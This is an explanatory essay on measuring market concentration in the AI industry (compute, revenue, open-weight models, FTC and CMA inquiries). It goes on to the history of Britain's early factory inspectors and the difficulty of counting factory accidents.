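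National shares are even harder to calculate. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) points out that a model may run in data centres in several countries, which makes the investment difficult to assign to any one of them. To measure how much it depends on foreign suppliers, a government would need more detailed trade statistics, as well as tables that trace what each country's industries buy from those of other countries.

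Model developers mostly use computing power that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, so OpenAI may not have used the most. The HHI would be about 2,200 if these five developers were the whole market, but they would contribute only a few hundred points if their shares were calculated from all AI computing power in the world.

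Applications are the least well measured. Coyle and Poquiz explain that official surveys usually lump purchases of AI services together with other software. An adoption rate, such as the Census Bureau's 25 percent, doesn't show which supplier a firm uses or how much it spends. Much of the AI people use is built into other products, like search engines or Microsoft 365, and has no separate price. Coyle and Poquiz suggest collecting records of the AI services firms buy and setting up business registers for AI companies. With those, a statistical office could at least list the sellers and add up their sales.

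### Who is the largest?

Even when the market is clearly defined, the ranking of companies depends on what analysts count. The table shows three invented companies. Company A runs a popular chatbot that most people use for free. Company B sells AI agents to software firms. Company C owns large data centres and uses many of its chips to rank advertisements.

| Measure | Company A | Company B | Company C | HHI |
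|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90% | 2% | 8% | 8,168 |
| Tokens processed | 30% | 50% | 20% | 3,800 |
| Revenue | 35% | 50% | 15% | 3,950 |
| Computing power | 25% | 20% | 55% | 4,050 |

Each of the three companies leads on at least one measure, and the index for users is more than twice as high as any other.

Revenue leaves out most of the people who use chatbots. According to figures from the first half of 2025 cited by Coyle and Poquiz, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and 400 million weekly users, so about 4 percent of users paid for that service. User counts, like adoption rates, don't measure how much each person uses AI. Many people also use more than one chatbot, so companies' shares of users can add up to more than 100 percent.

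Token counts reflect the amount of use better, although some models need more tokens than others for the same job. Companies use computing power for research as well as for serving customers, so a company that is training a large new model can look bigger by this measure than its sales suggest. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between the two uses in 2025.

Companies also record revenue differently. When customers reach its models through another company's cloud, Anthropic counts everything they pay as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counted only 20 percent before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If customers spent $100 on each company's models this way, Anthropic would have recorded $100 and OpenAI $20, so Anthropic would appear to have 83 percent of a market the two shared equally. A common accounting rule, like the uniform accounts that American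 regulators once imposed on railways, would remove this difference.

### Models that leave no record of a sale

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them. A firm that runs a copy on its own machines pays for chips and electricity but not for the model. If it rents a copy from a cloud company instead, the cloud company records a sale, but the developer may receive nothing.

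In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. Customers' payments for Cursor count as revenue for an American application company, even if a Chinese developer trained the model behind it.

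Sales data can give a partial picture of a single firm's AI suppliers, as DoorDash shows. FTC staff noted in 2025 that DoorDash accessed the models behind its voice assistant through Amazon's cloud, and an analyst could count the resulting bill. DoorDash would receive no such bill for models it downloaded and ran itself, so its spending would show its American suppliers but not its Chinese ones.

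Download counts measure how often a model is copied rather than how much it is used. One company may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, while another company's test software may download the same model hundreds of times and never use it. Cloud companies that host open-weight models know how many tokens their customers process, but only for the copies they host. Researchers could survey firms about which models they run and for roughly what share of their AI work. This would also cover models run on private machines, although many respondents won't know which model is inside the software they buy.

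Computing power gives a very rough upper limit on the use of open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. Open-weight models use some of the rest, but so do smaller developers, robotics, biology, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. The open-weight share could be a great deal of the remaining capacity, but the estimate doesn't show how much.

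A large share also gives the developer of an open-weight model less control over customers, because it can't cut off those who already have a copy or raise the price they pay. In the opening example, a supplier with 5 percent of use adds the same amount to the HHI whether or not it can do these things. But customers can still become dependent on a free model. The committee chairs warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years, and they want to bar the models from federal contract work. Enforcing such a ban would probably require contractors to disclose which models they use, and those disclosures would provide some of the missing data.

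### What market shares leave out

Market shares don't reflect ownership ties between companies, and several of the largest AI companies own parts of one another. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, according to press reports and company statements that the FTC's staff collected. Google also develops models that compete with Anthropic's.

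Suppose that in the example of four sellers, the company with 20 percent of revenue bought a large stake in the company with 10 percent. The HHI would stay at 3,000 because there would still be four sellers. If the stake gave the buyer full control, it would make more sense to count the two as one company, which would raise the HHI to 3,400. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. The right figure for a case like theirs would be somewhere in between, because an investor without votes doesn't have control but still has less reason to compete hard against a company whose profits it shares.

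Investment can also inflate a cloud company's sales. The FTC's staff found that the partnerships required developers to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. If a cloud company invested $4 billion in a developer and the developer spent $3 billion of it renting that company's computers, the cloud company's revenue would rise by $3 billion and its market share would grow, even if it gained no other customers. One cloud company also noted internally that it risked little by building capacity for its partner, because it could resell that capacity or use it itself.

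Some contracts restrict what a developer can offer elsewhere. At least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not attract customers by releasing a new model to them first or selling them a much better version.

Market share also doesn't show how hard it is for customers to leave a supplier. If two suppliers have the same share, the one that is harder to leave has more power over its customers. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes in its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Changing chips can be difficult too, because Nvidia's widely used CUDA software works only with Nvidia's chips.

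Many small companies may also depend on the same large one. Suppose 100 applications each have 1 percent of sales, which gives an HHI of only 100. If 60 of them run on one company's model, 30 on another's and 10 on a third's, the HHI for the model companies is 3,600 + 900 + 100, or 4,600. To measure this dependence, an agency would have to ask each application company which model it uses and whether it has tested a replacement.

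A company can absorb a rival without a conventional merger. In 2024, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each hired the leaders of an AI start-up (Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, respectively) and reportedly paid to license its technology. The start-ups remained separate companies, so a list of mergers would not include these deals. Revenue shares might eventually show that a start-up had shrunk, but not that its staff were now building models for a larger competitor.

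### What regulators found out

Most of these details became public because a regulator could demand them. In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study business practices without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied documents until September 2024, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025.

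The documents revealed details that a survey of customers could not have shown. One cloud company received weekly figures on its partner's revenue, as well as customer numbers. Another saw its partnership as a temporary arrangement until its own model was competitive. One complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips, and one admitted in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.

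Readers often can't tell which company wrote what, because the FTC had to remove or disguise confidential information. The staff also did not define a market or calculate market shares, and they left judgement about the effect on competition to a fuller analysis.

Ferguson, then a commissioner, thought even the staff's cautious list of possible effects went too far. He voted to publish the report but, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), advised readers to skip that part because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. This is a fair criticism of the predictions, but it doesn't affect what the documents established about the contracts.

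Ferguson became the FTC's chair soon afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the agency was continuing a wide antitrust investigation of Microsoft, opened in the last days of the Biden administration. A year later, as part of that investigation, the FTC sent compulsory demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency also subpoenaed those two companies in October 2026, but for records on safety incidents.

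In Britain, the CMA examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection and the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and closed all three cases. It went further in cloud computing, where it began a market investigation in October 2023. Such investigations let the CMA require companies to provide data, and this one produced the spending shares. The final decision, dated July 31, 2025 in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services. That status would let the CMA set rules for how each company treats its customers and rivals.

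The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to pursue this for the time being, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls a surprise. Instead, it accepted non-binding commitments from the two companies. Tech Policy Press reports that these cover the fees customers pay to move their data out and how well different clouds work together. The CMA also opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software and commissioned research into whether customers could switch to alternatives. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for that software. On cloud services, the CMA (2026) concluded that both companies had taken some steps but customers still needed more choice.

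Both regulators obtained better evidence than outsiders could, but neither collected it repeatedly. By the time the CMA's board responded to the cloud findings, two and a half years had passed since the investigation began. The FTC's documents end in September 2024, before most of Anthropic's growth. A regulator that asked for a few of the same figures every year, such as computing power sold to each large customer and the length of exclusive contracts, would have a baseline. (The choice between compulsory requests and other routes to company data is a separate question.)

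### Entrenchment or rapid entry?

The evidence can be read as showing that a few large companies are securing their position. The five largest owners' share of AI computing power rose by eight percentage points in less than two years. The cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. In a 2026 briefing, Brookings warns that concentrated suppliers and high switching costs make it hard for firms to change providers or negotiate better terms, so the gains from AI may not spread widely.

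The leading model developers may also crowd out everyone else. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and their share grows by a third each year because they add computing power faster than the rest of the world. It would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. The illustration is not a forecast, and Epoch AI expects that growth would slow as the two companies had less room to expand.

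The AI industry can also be seen as competitive, with new competitors arriving and prices falling. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI once depended on Microsoft alone for cloud computing but has since signed deals with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's are not far behind the best models in quality. Coyle and Poquiz note that AI services often improve a great deal without a matching change in price, so customers pay less for the same quality even if their subscription price stays the same. Ferguson thinks AI may be the most serious challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology companies.

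These readings are compatible to some extent, because they concern different layers of the industry. Model developers' rankings have changed quickly, but the computers they use still mostly belong to the same few companies. When Anthropic grows, it rents more computing power from Amazon and Google, which also own shares in it. A new developer's success is therefore good evidence of competition among models, but it can also strengthen the companies that own the data centres. Those companies' combined share of computing power has risen, when it should have fallen if AI were already weakening their control of it. AI might still threaten their older businesses, such as search and office software.

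Prices could help show whether firms have market power, but only when compared with costs. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so even a monopolist might charge less for the same work over time. The recent rise in chip rental prices could reflect either a temporary shortage or the owners' power to charge more. If there is only a shortage, rents should fall as new data centres open. Rents that stayed high while chips became cheaper and stood idle would be stronger evidence of market power than an HHI above 1,800.

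## How did Britain's factory inspectors get the power to find out?

Britain began limiting children's working hours in textile mills in 1802, but for three decades the government had no dependable way to learn whether mill owners obeyed. The Factory Act of 1833 created four inspectors and gave them the power to enter mills. Over the next twenty years Parliament revised their powers and rewrote the rules on age and hours so that an inspector could tell when someone had broken them. Leonard Horner, the most influential of the four, was responsible for Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, from 1836 to 1859.

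### Laws left to local magistrates

The act of 1802 limited apprentices, mostly poor children whom parishes had sent to the mills, to twelve hours' work a day. It relied on justices of the peace, local gentlemen who served as magistrates, to appoint two visitors who could enter a mill at any time. The law therefore included a power of entry from the start, but nobody had the job of using it. *A History of Factory Legislation*, by Hutchins and Harrison, reports that some justices visited mills, while people in some districts did not know the act existed. One justice reported that sixteen apprentices shared a bedroom fit for eight, but he apparently never measured the room.

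The act also gave the justices no authority over the hours of children who lived with their parents. As steam replaced water power, owners soon built mills in towns, where they could hire these children. An act of 1819 covered all children in cotton mills, banning work under the age of nine and limiting those under sixteen to twelve hours a day. The reforming mill owner Robert Owen had proposed paid, qualified inspectors in his draft, but Parliament again left enforcement to the justices.

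Some justices owned mills. In 1825 Parliament barred mill owners and their fathers and sons from hearing cases, and in 1831 it added their brothers. But the same two acts cut the time limit for making a complaint from three months to three weeks. From 1825 an employer was also free of blame for hiring a child under nine if a parent had declared the child old enough.

Another approach was to give informers half of any fine, but £5 or £10 was poor compensation for the risk. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only the workers could inform. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1832 that a worker who did so could not find another job anywhere in the district.

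Many workers also had their own reasons to keep quiet. Spinners often hired their own child assistants, known as piecers. In seventy Lancashire mills, workers rather than owners employed about half of those under eighteen. A spinner with three piecers could send out one at a time and make the other two do the work of three. The owner could then point to the children leaving and claim that none worked more than twelve hours, when perhaps half had worked thirteen and a half.

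A royal commission concluded in 1833 that the existing law was "almost entirely inoperative". Lord Ashley, Parliament's leading campaigner for shorter working hours, wanted larger fines, larger rewards for informers and sworn quarterly statements from employers. Hutchins and Harrison argue that none of this would have persuaded workers to complain against their own interests. The commission instead recommended travelling inspectors. Some manufacturers had suggested resident inspectors in each district, but the commission thought that would cost too much.

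### What the inspectors could do in 1833

The *Factories Act 1833* applied to most textile mills. It banned mills other than silk mills from employing children under nine, and limited older children to nine hours a day and 48 hours a week. That limit applied up to the age of eleven at first and thirteen by 1836. Anyone else under eighteen could work up to twelve hours a day, but not between 8.30 at night and 5.30 in the morning.

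The four inspectors could enter any mill at any hour while it was running, question people under oath and copy the registers. They could make rules that bound everyone under the act and order an owner to record and send them any information they thought they needed. An inspector could also sit as a magistrate, even when he had written the rule and seen it broken himself, and fine the offender between £1 and £20, with almost no right of appeal.

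These powers had two weaknesses. The largest fine for obstructing an inspector was £10, half the largest fine for breaking the rules on hours, so an owner with a lot to hide might do better to keep the inspector out. The inspectors' assistants, called superintendents, could enter a mill's schoolroom and office but not the rooms used for manufacturing, and that left only the four inspectors in the United Kingdom with a legal right to enter a working factory floor without the owner's permission.

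Horner, a linen merchant and respected geologist who had served on the royal commission, owed his post to political friends. According to Martin's *Leonard Horner*, he expected most manufacturers to cooperate and was soon disillusioned. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) reports that after taking over Lancashire in 1836, Horner inspected 596 mills in five weeks and began prosecutions against 114 owners. That is about twenty mills per working day, so his superintendents must have made many of the visits, and most visits must have been short.

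### The bargain of 1844

The *Factories Act 1844* took away the inspectors' power to act as magistrates and most of their power to make rules. But the act, which Horner helped to draft, also wrote their working methods into law. An owner could dismiss a regulation as one official's opinion, but not an act of Parliament. Martin adds that the inspectors had asked for some of the reductions in their powers.

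In exchange, the inspectors got much better access. Superintendents, now called sub-inspectors, could enter every part of a factory. There were fifteen of them in 1845, so the number of officials with a full right of entry rose from four to nineteen. Inspectors and sub-inspectors could also enter by day any place they had reason to believe was a factory. They could question workers in private, including anyone who had left factory work within the past two months, and require them to sign a statement.

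Obstructing an inspector had been an offence since 1833, but the new act listed what counted as obstruction, which made the charge harder for owners to dispute. The list included hiding a child, knowingly delaying an inspector at the door, withholding a register and refusing to answer questions.

Anyone who opened a factory now had to notify the inspectors' new London office within a month, giving its location, the kind of work and the amount of power it used. The office could use these notices to keep an up-to-date list of factories. Such a list shows which factories nobody has visited and makes it possible to calculate the number of offences per factory.

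Losing their role as magistrates weakened the inspectors, because they now had to take every case to a local bench. Horner sometimes behaved as if he still had his old powers. In 1850 he demanded that the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, declare one bench's decision illegal, but Grey refused.

### How old is this child?

The limits on hours depended on age, but England did not register births until 1837. A child registered that year would turn nine in 1846 and thirteen in 1850, so the inspectors had to rely on other evidence of age for more than the inspectorate's first decade.

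Under the 1833 act, a surgeon or physician had to certify that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a child of at least nine, and an older child needed another certificate to work a full day. Hutchins and Harrison describe how this went wrong. Dentists and cow-doctors signed certificates. Qualified surgeons depended on mill owners and workers for their income, and some were lenient in judging whether a child looked nine. People sent a strong older child to the surgeon, then used the certificate to get a younger one into the mill. One boy in Glasgow collected certificates from several doctors and sold them for a shilling or two each.

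In *Inspectors of Factories*, a January 1839 report to the Home Secretary, Horner described a girl he had noticed at a mill near Bury. She was working twelve hours a day and looked too young for her certificate, which gave her age as thirteen. Her father, who employed her as his piecer, admitted that she was between eleven and twelve. The certificate was more than two years old, so she had been working full days since she was little more than nine. The surgeon could not explain it. Horner thought the mill's owner had not known, and he blamed parents and spinners as much as masters. He also reported that forged baptism certificates had become more common, and that word of an inspector's arrival spread quickly enough for people to hide children.

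The inspectors first tried to control who examined the children. Robert Rickards, the first inspector for the Manchester district, accepted certificates only from surgeons he had chosen. The Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, at first refused to support this but later gave way, and Horner and the other inspectors adopted the same rule. Surgeons in Rickards's district also kept duplicate certificates and took them round the mills to check whether the children at work were the ones they had examined. The 1844 act gave inspectors a clear right to appoint these surgeons and excluded any surgeon with a financial interest in a factory.

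Horner also experimented with having the surgeons check height and the state of the teeth, which are more objective than a general impression. Two surgeons might disagree about whether a girl looked thirteen, but they should agree on how tall she was, so parents and employers could not get round a height standard by looking for a more obliging surgeon. The results could still be wrong, since a tall eleven-year-old could pass as thirteen and an undernourished fourteen-year-old could fail.

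Even when reliable birth certificates became available, Horner told his surgeons to keep judging children by their strength and appearance and to accept documents only in disputed cases. Martin thinks Horner probably had no legal right to do this. Horner did have an argument for it, since the law was meant to protect children too weak for a full day's work, and a birth certificate didn't show how strong a child was. The certificate could also belong to another child.

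### How long has this child worked?

Horner told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that night work was fairly easy to detect. Lights in the windows revealed it, and rival manufacturers watched one another. But nothing visible from outside showed how many hours a particular child had worked.

Some owners employed children in relays, so that three children working eight hours each could replace two older ones working twelve. Horner supported relays at first, but many owners changed the children's hours from day to day, which made them almost impossible to check. He came to prefer fixed half-days, with one group of children working before the midday meal and another after it. An inspector who saw the same child in the morning and the afternoon would then know that something was wrong. The 1844 act cut children's hours to six and a half a day, which made half-days practical.

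The same problem arose with women and with young people aged thirteen to seventeen. The 1844 act limited them to twelve hours a day and an act of 1847 to ten, but the hours could fall anywhere between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. Some owners moved people in and out of work throughout those fifteen hours, a practice known as "false relays".

Suppose an inspector found a sixteen-year-old at her machine at seven in the evening, and she had started at 5.30 that morning. If she had spent three and a half hours away from work, she had worked exactly ten hours and the owner had obeyed the law. If she had been away for only an hour and a half, she had worked twelve. The inspector would see the same thing in both cases, so he would have to watch her all day or trust the owner's register.

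Officials disagreed about whether to prosecute. In August 1849 the Home Office told Horner that Grey thought it inexpedient to charge owners who used young people in relays. According to Cawood, Horner replied that relays violated the purpose of the law and asked whether Grey was ordering him to stop prosecuting. Grey answered that he did not intend to interfere with the inspectors' discretion. Meanwhile James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland, publicly defended the owners' right to use relays of children. A low number of prosecutions in Scotland could therefore reflect Stuart's opinions rather than the owners' behaviour.

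Parliament settled the matter by fixing a normal working day, completing the change with the act of 1853. All the women, young people and children in a factory now had to work within the same twelve hours, either from six to six or from seven to seven. If a mill opened at six, a girl working at her machine at seven in the evening was evidence of an offence, however long she had rested during the day. An inspector only had to check the time, and a neighbour could see that the mill was still running.

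A rule that is easy to check can restrict more than its stated purpose requires. An owner could no longer spread a legal number of hours over a longer day, even if nobody was overworked. The rule also affected men's hours, because most mills could not run without women and children. One member of Parliament had objected in 1844 that a ten-hour limit for women and young people would in practice stop the engines after ten hours. Martin notes that Horner himself opposed a normal day in 1837, agreeing that limiting mills to twelve hours of running time a day would be disastrous. He changed his mind within a few years, as he saw more of how the law worked.

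### Reports that embarrassed ministers

The 1833 act required each inspector to report to the Home Secretary at least twice a year on his visits and on the condition of the mills and the children. The inspectors also had to meet twice a year to make their rules as uniform as possible. Their reports were public, and *The Times* regularly printed extracts and members of Parliament quoted them in debates. Hutchins and Harrison think that bad factory law came more often from ignorance of how people lived than from reluctance to help them, and that the reports did much to correct that ignorance.

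The reports also helped the inspectors get better powers. Bartrip (1982), in *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875*, notes that even historians who disagree about why Victorian government grew accept that inspectors had a leading part in it. Horner used his reports to describe loopholes, and he sent the Home Secretary draft bills whether or not anyone had asked for them. The Home Office barred controversial matters from reports and often told him to revise his, but he wrote to his daughter in 1849 that he would "tell the facts – whether they tell against the government or not".

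In 1855 the manufacturers formed what became the National Association of Factory Occupiers and petitioned Grey to dismiss Horner. Grey kept him but told him to moderate his language. The following year Horner wrote in a report that certain magistrates and manufacturers were deliberately defying the purpose of the law on dangerous machinery. The Home Office asked him to revise the report, and he refused.

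Horner's independence made his reports more credible, but they were not neutral, because he enforced the law he was describing and wanted to strengthen it. His tone also varied with his audience. In his report of January 1839, he wrote that most mills observed the main provisions fairly well. In a private letter after he retired, he claimed that nine-tenths of the people who employed children cared nothing about them. Both statements can be true, since an owner may obey a law for fear of a fine, but only the first is evidence about compliance.

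### Magistrates, fines and too few staff

Even a well-documented case could fail in court. In 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths, a prominent firm in Bolton with a reputation for treating its workers well. The owners sat alongside the four magistrates, who dismissed three charges on technical grounds and convicted the firm on three others. They fined it the minimum, £3 in total, when they could have fined it £60. Cawood points out that paying such fines was cheaper than ceasing to employ the children involved.

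Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840 for employing a child under thirteen, and this time he had a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates agreed that the firm had broken the law but acquitted it because the breach was not "wilful or grossly negligent". They fined the child's father £1 instead. In 1849 Horner complained that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions.

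Witnesses were another difficulty because most depended on the accused for their jobs. Martin describes blatant intimidation that magistrates ignored. Anonymous information was safer. In 1849 a sub-inspector found nothing wrong at a mill in Earby. That night someone from the mill sent him a tip, and he found under-age children hidden in the latrines.

The inspectorate was also very small. Martin counts eight sub-inspectors in 1833 and 15 in 1845. Their number reached 20 by 1864, 35 by 1868 and 55 by 1878, but the number per factory may not have risen at all, because the law came to cover more factories. The Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)* notes that the first inspectors dealt only with textiles, whereas an act of 1878 covered almost all manufacturing.

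Paperwork took up much of their time. In 1838 the House of Commons asked for the number of people employed and the power used in every factory. One of Horner's four superintendents spent more than a month on the answers for his district alone, and Horner expected him to need nearly as long again to finish. Some of the staff were dishonest. One superintendent seemed to be pocketing fines, and another lost his job for taking money from mill owners. The 1833 act allowed whoever brought a successful case to receive half the fine, but Horner forbade his superintendents to accept any of it, so that nobody could accuse them of prosecuting for profit.

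### Did inspection work?

Historians disagree about how effective the early inspectors were, partly because the number of prosecutions is hard to interpret. A low number could mean that most owners obeyed the law, or that inspectors missed offences, preferred to give warnings, or expected to lose in court.

Martin emphasises Horner's persistence and persuasion. Horner dined with the leading manufacturers, obtained promises from them, and usually went to court only when persuasion had failed or an owner had broken his word. Martin suspects that Horner would have prosecuted more often if the law had contained fewer loopholes. In a 1980 article on enforcement between 1844 and 1864, Bartrip and Fenn put more weight on scarce resources. The inspectors had too few staff to bring many prosecutions. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since a warning took an inspector much less time than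 a day in court, especially in front of hostile magistrates.

*The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (Peacock, 1984) took a more favourable view of the record, and Bartrip replied in *Success or failure?* (1985). A high conviction rate would show that inspectors chose their cases well, but would not by itself show that children worked shorter hours. In the Ashworth case of 1837, for example, Horner won half of his charges, but the fines were too small to change how a large firm behaved. The better evidence of success is that the rules became easier to check, because after 1853 an owner who cheated had to do so where people could see it.

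The economist Howard Marvel questioned the purpose of the 1833 act, arguing in 1977 that large mill owners gained from it because its limits were harder on their smaller competitors, particularly those who relied on water power. There is good evidence that some large owners thought this way. Hutchins and Harrison record that larger manufacturers supported tougher rules on night work in 1831 to stop smaller neighbours from working longer hours. The royal commission remarked that the manufacturers who asked for inspectors mostly wanted to bring other factories' hours down to their own.

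But the act also let water-powered mills work up to three extra hours a week to make up for time lost to drought or flood, a concession that a law designed to ruin them would be unlikely to include. In 1836 manufacturers pressed for a bill to weaken the act. The government dropped the bill after it passed a vote by a majority of only two. Henry Ashworth, whose large firm should have benefited from the act, became president of the association that tried to have Horner dismissed. Marvel's argument therefore explains why some large owners supported the act better than it explains how manufacturers as a whole behaved.

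Owners acting out of self-interest could still want effective inspection. An owner who already kept to shorter hours benefited from the law only if inspectors caught competitors who did not. From the 1860s some manufacturers in the lace and hosiery trades asked Parliament to bring them under the Factory Acts, because they saw no other way to guarantee fair competition.

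## Why were factory accidents so hard to count?

An inspector could see an unfenced machine, but he was almost never there when it hurt someone. He relied on others to report accidents, and the rules on what they had to report kept changing. In about 1840 Robert Baker, an inspector in Leeds, tried counting hospital patients instead. Kipling and Gow's *Legislation and Accident Prevention* reports that he found one hospital had treated 261 people after mill accidents, 95 of them under fifteen. Baker could not tell how much larger the real total was, because other hospitals took such cases too and many injured people sought treatment in private houses.

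### Two injuries under five rules

The Factory Act of 1844 required factories to report an accident to the certifying surgeon, the doctor who also checked children's ages, if the injured worker could not return to work by nine o'clock the next morning. Absence is easier to verify than the seriousness of a wound, but a worker who couldn't afford to lose a day's pay might come back with a bandaged hand, and the accident would not count.

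Parliament changed the threshold several times. The table applies each rule to two invented injuries. In one, a power loom cuts a weaver's hand and she misses one full day of work. In the other, a man falls on the stairs and misses five.

| In force from | Injuries to report | Loom injury, one day missed | Fall, five days missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | Worker cannot return by 9 a.m. the next day | Counted | Counted |
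| 1871 (1867 in iron mills and blast furnaces) | 48 hours' absence | Not counted | Counted |
| 1891 | Worker cannot do five hours' work on any day of the next three | Unclear | Counted |
| 1906 | One whole day's absence for machinery accidents, more than seven days for most others | Counted | Not counted |
| 1925 | More than three days unable to earn full wages at the usual job | Not counted | Counted |

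The weaver's case is unclear under the 1891 rule because "any day" could mean that one lost day was enough or that she had to lose all three. The *Notice of Accidents Act 1906* counted the smaller injury but not the larger one, because it set a lower threshold for power-driven machinery and a few other dangers, such as molten metal, explosions and electricity. That suited an inspector who wanted to know which machines to fence, but it made the total a poor measure of how many workers were badly hurt. The totals for 1870 and 1872 measured different things, and so did those for 1905 and 1907.

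Even the count of deaths, which didn't depend on a rule about absence, depended on which workplaces the law covered. Raw (2013), in *Compassion Without Compensation*, puts reported factory deaths at about 45 a year up to 1867 and at 400 or more afterwards, and attributes much of the increase to wider reporting requirements. Acts passed between 1861 and 1867 had extended the law to virtually all factories with at least fifty workers.

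Even when the rules stayed the same, the choice of years to compare could change the result. In 1914 a member of Parliament asked how much factory deaths had risen since 1909. According to Hansard (1914), the Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, answered that they had risen 38.4 percent, from 946 to 1,309. He objected that 1909 had been a year of very slack trade, with the fewest deaths since 1900, and said that the rise since 1907 was only 11 percent. But the 1907 figure was the highest available from before 1909. Deaths per worker would have been a fairer measure, because fewer people are at risk when trade is slack.

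An official committee concluded in 1911 that nobody could prove with figures that safety improvements had reduced accidents. Sir Duncan Wilson, the chief inspector, gave the reasons in 1939. Manufacturing methods, the number of people at risk, the definition of an accident and the share of accidents that employers reported had all changed. So had sick pay and insurance, which affect how long people stay off work.

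Kipling and Gow's most convincing comparison avoids most of these problems. Sir Wilfrid Garrett, another chief inspector, had known one large steelworks throughout his career. He recalled that it averaged two deaths a month in 1911, but that by 1941 its managers were disturbed if there were more than two a year. This is only one man's recollection of one works, but the workforce stayed about the same size and the definition of a death hardly changed.

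### Twelve deaths or four thousand accidents?

The engine in a steam-powered mill turned long shafts, many of them horizontal and near the ceiling, and straps carried the motion to the machines. A strap could catch a worker's foot, wind round the shaft and drag him up to the ceiling. The 1844 act required owners to fence all the gearing securely, but magistrates disagreed about whether that included shafts high above people's heads. One court refused to convict an owner over such shafts, and in 1850 Leonard Horner wanted the Home Secretary to declare that decision illegal.

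A circular of January 31, 1854, ordered mill owners to obey this part of the law strictly. A deputation replied that fencing overhead shafts was impossible, expensive and a fire risk, and that shafts at that height were harmless. The Home Office gave way, and in a circular of March 15 it suspended the order and suggested cheaper precautions, such as a strap-hook to stop a loose strap from winding round a shaft. It added that the best proof that these precautions were enough would be "the absence of accidents hereafter".

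This was a poor test for any single mill. *Hard Times and the Factory Controversy* (Fielding and Smith, 1970) reports that the same circular put the number of people killed or maimed by unfenced shafts at just over forty a year. One inspector had 2,000 factories in his district, so the great majority of mills with bare shafts would have had no such accident in a given year. The Home Office withdrew the concession in January 1855. That April, Charles Dickens's weekly magazine *Household Words* reported that deaths and mutilations had been as frequent as ever over the past year and that few owners had adopted the precautions.

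Mill owners formed the National Association of Factory Occupiers in Manchester on April 17, 1855. They had already agreed to raise at least £5,000 to defend members against prosecution, partly through a levy based on each mill's horse-power. Henry Morley, one of Dickens's regular assistants, attacked them in a series of articles in Dickens's magazine. Harriet Martineau, a well-known writer on economics who had also contributed to the magazine, defended them in a pamphlet. The association published it and, as Raw notes, paid her 100 guineas.

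Both sides relied on the inspectors' reports, but their annual figures ranged from about a dozen to several thousand.

| Annual figure | Who used it | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | Martineau | Deaths on shafts |
| 39 | Morley and Dickens | Deaths from all factory machinery |
| Just over 40 | Home Office circular | People killed or maimed by unfenced shafts |
| 2,000 | Morley | People "mangled or murdered" by "deadly shafts" |
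| About 4,000 | The association's chairman, and later Morley and Dickens | All reported machinery accidents |

Martineau's figure of twelve deaths a year was sound for what it covered, since the inspectors had recorded six deaths and thirteen mutilations in half a year. But she left out everyone who survived with an injury, as well as deaths on other machinery that the law required owners to fence. At one point she wrote that twelve was the number of deaths from all kinds of factory machinery. Household Words corrected her with the two latest half-yearly reports, which listed 21 and 18 deaths.

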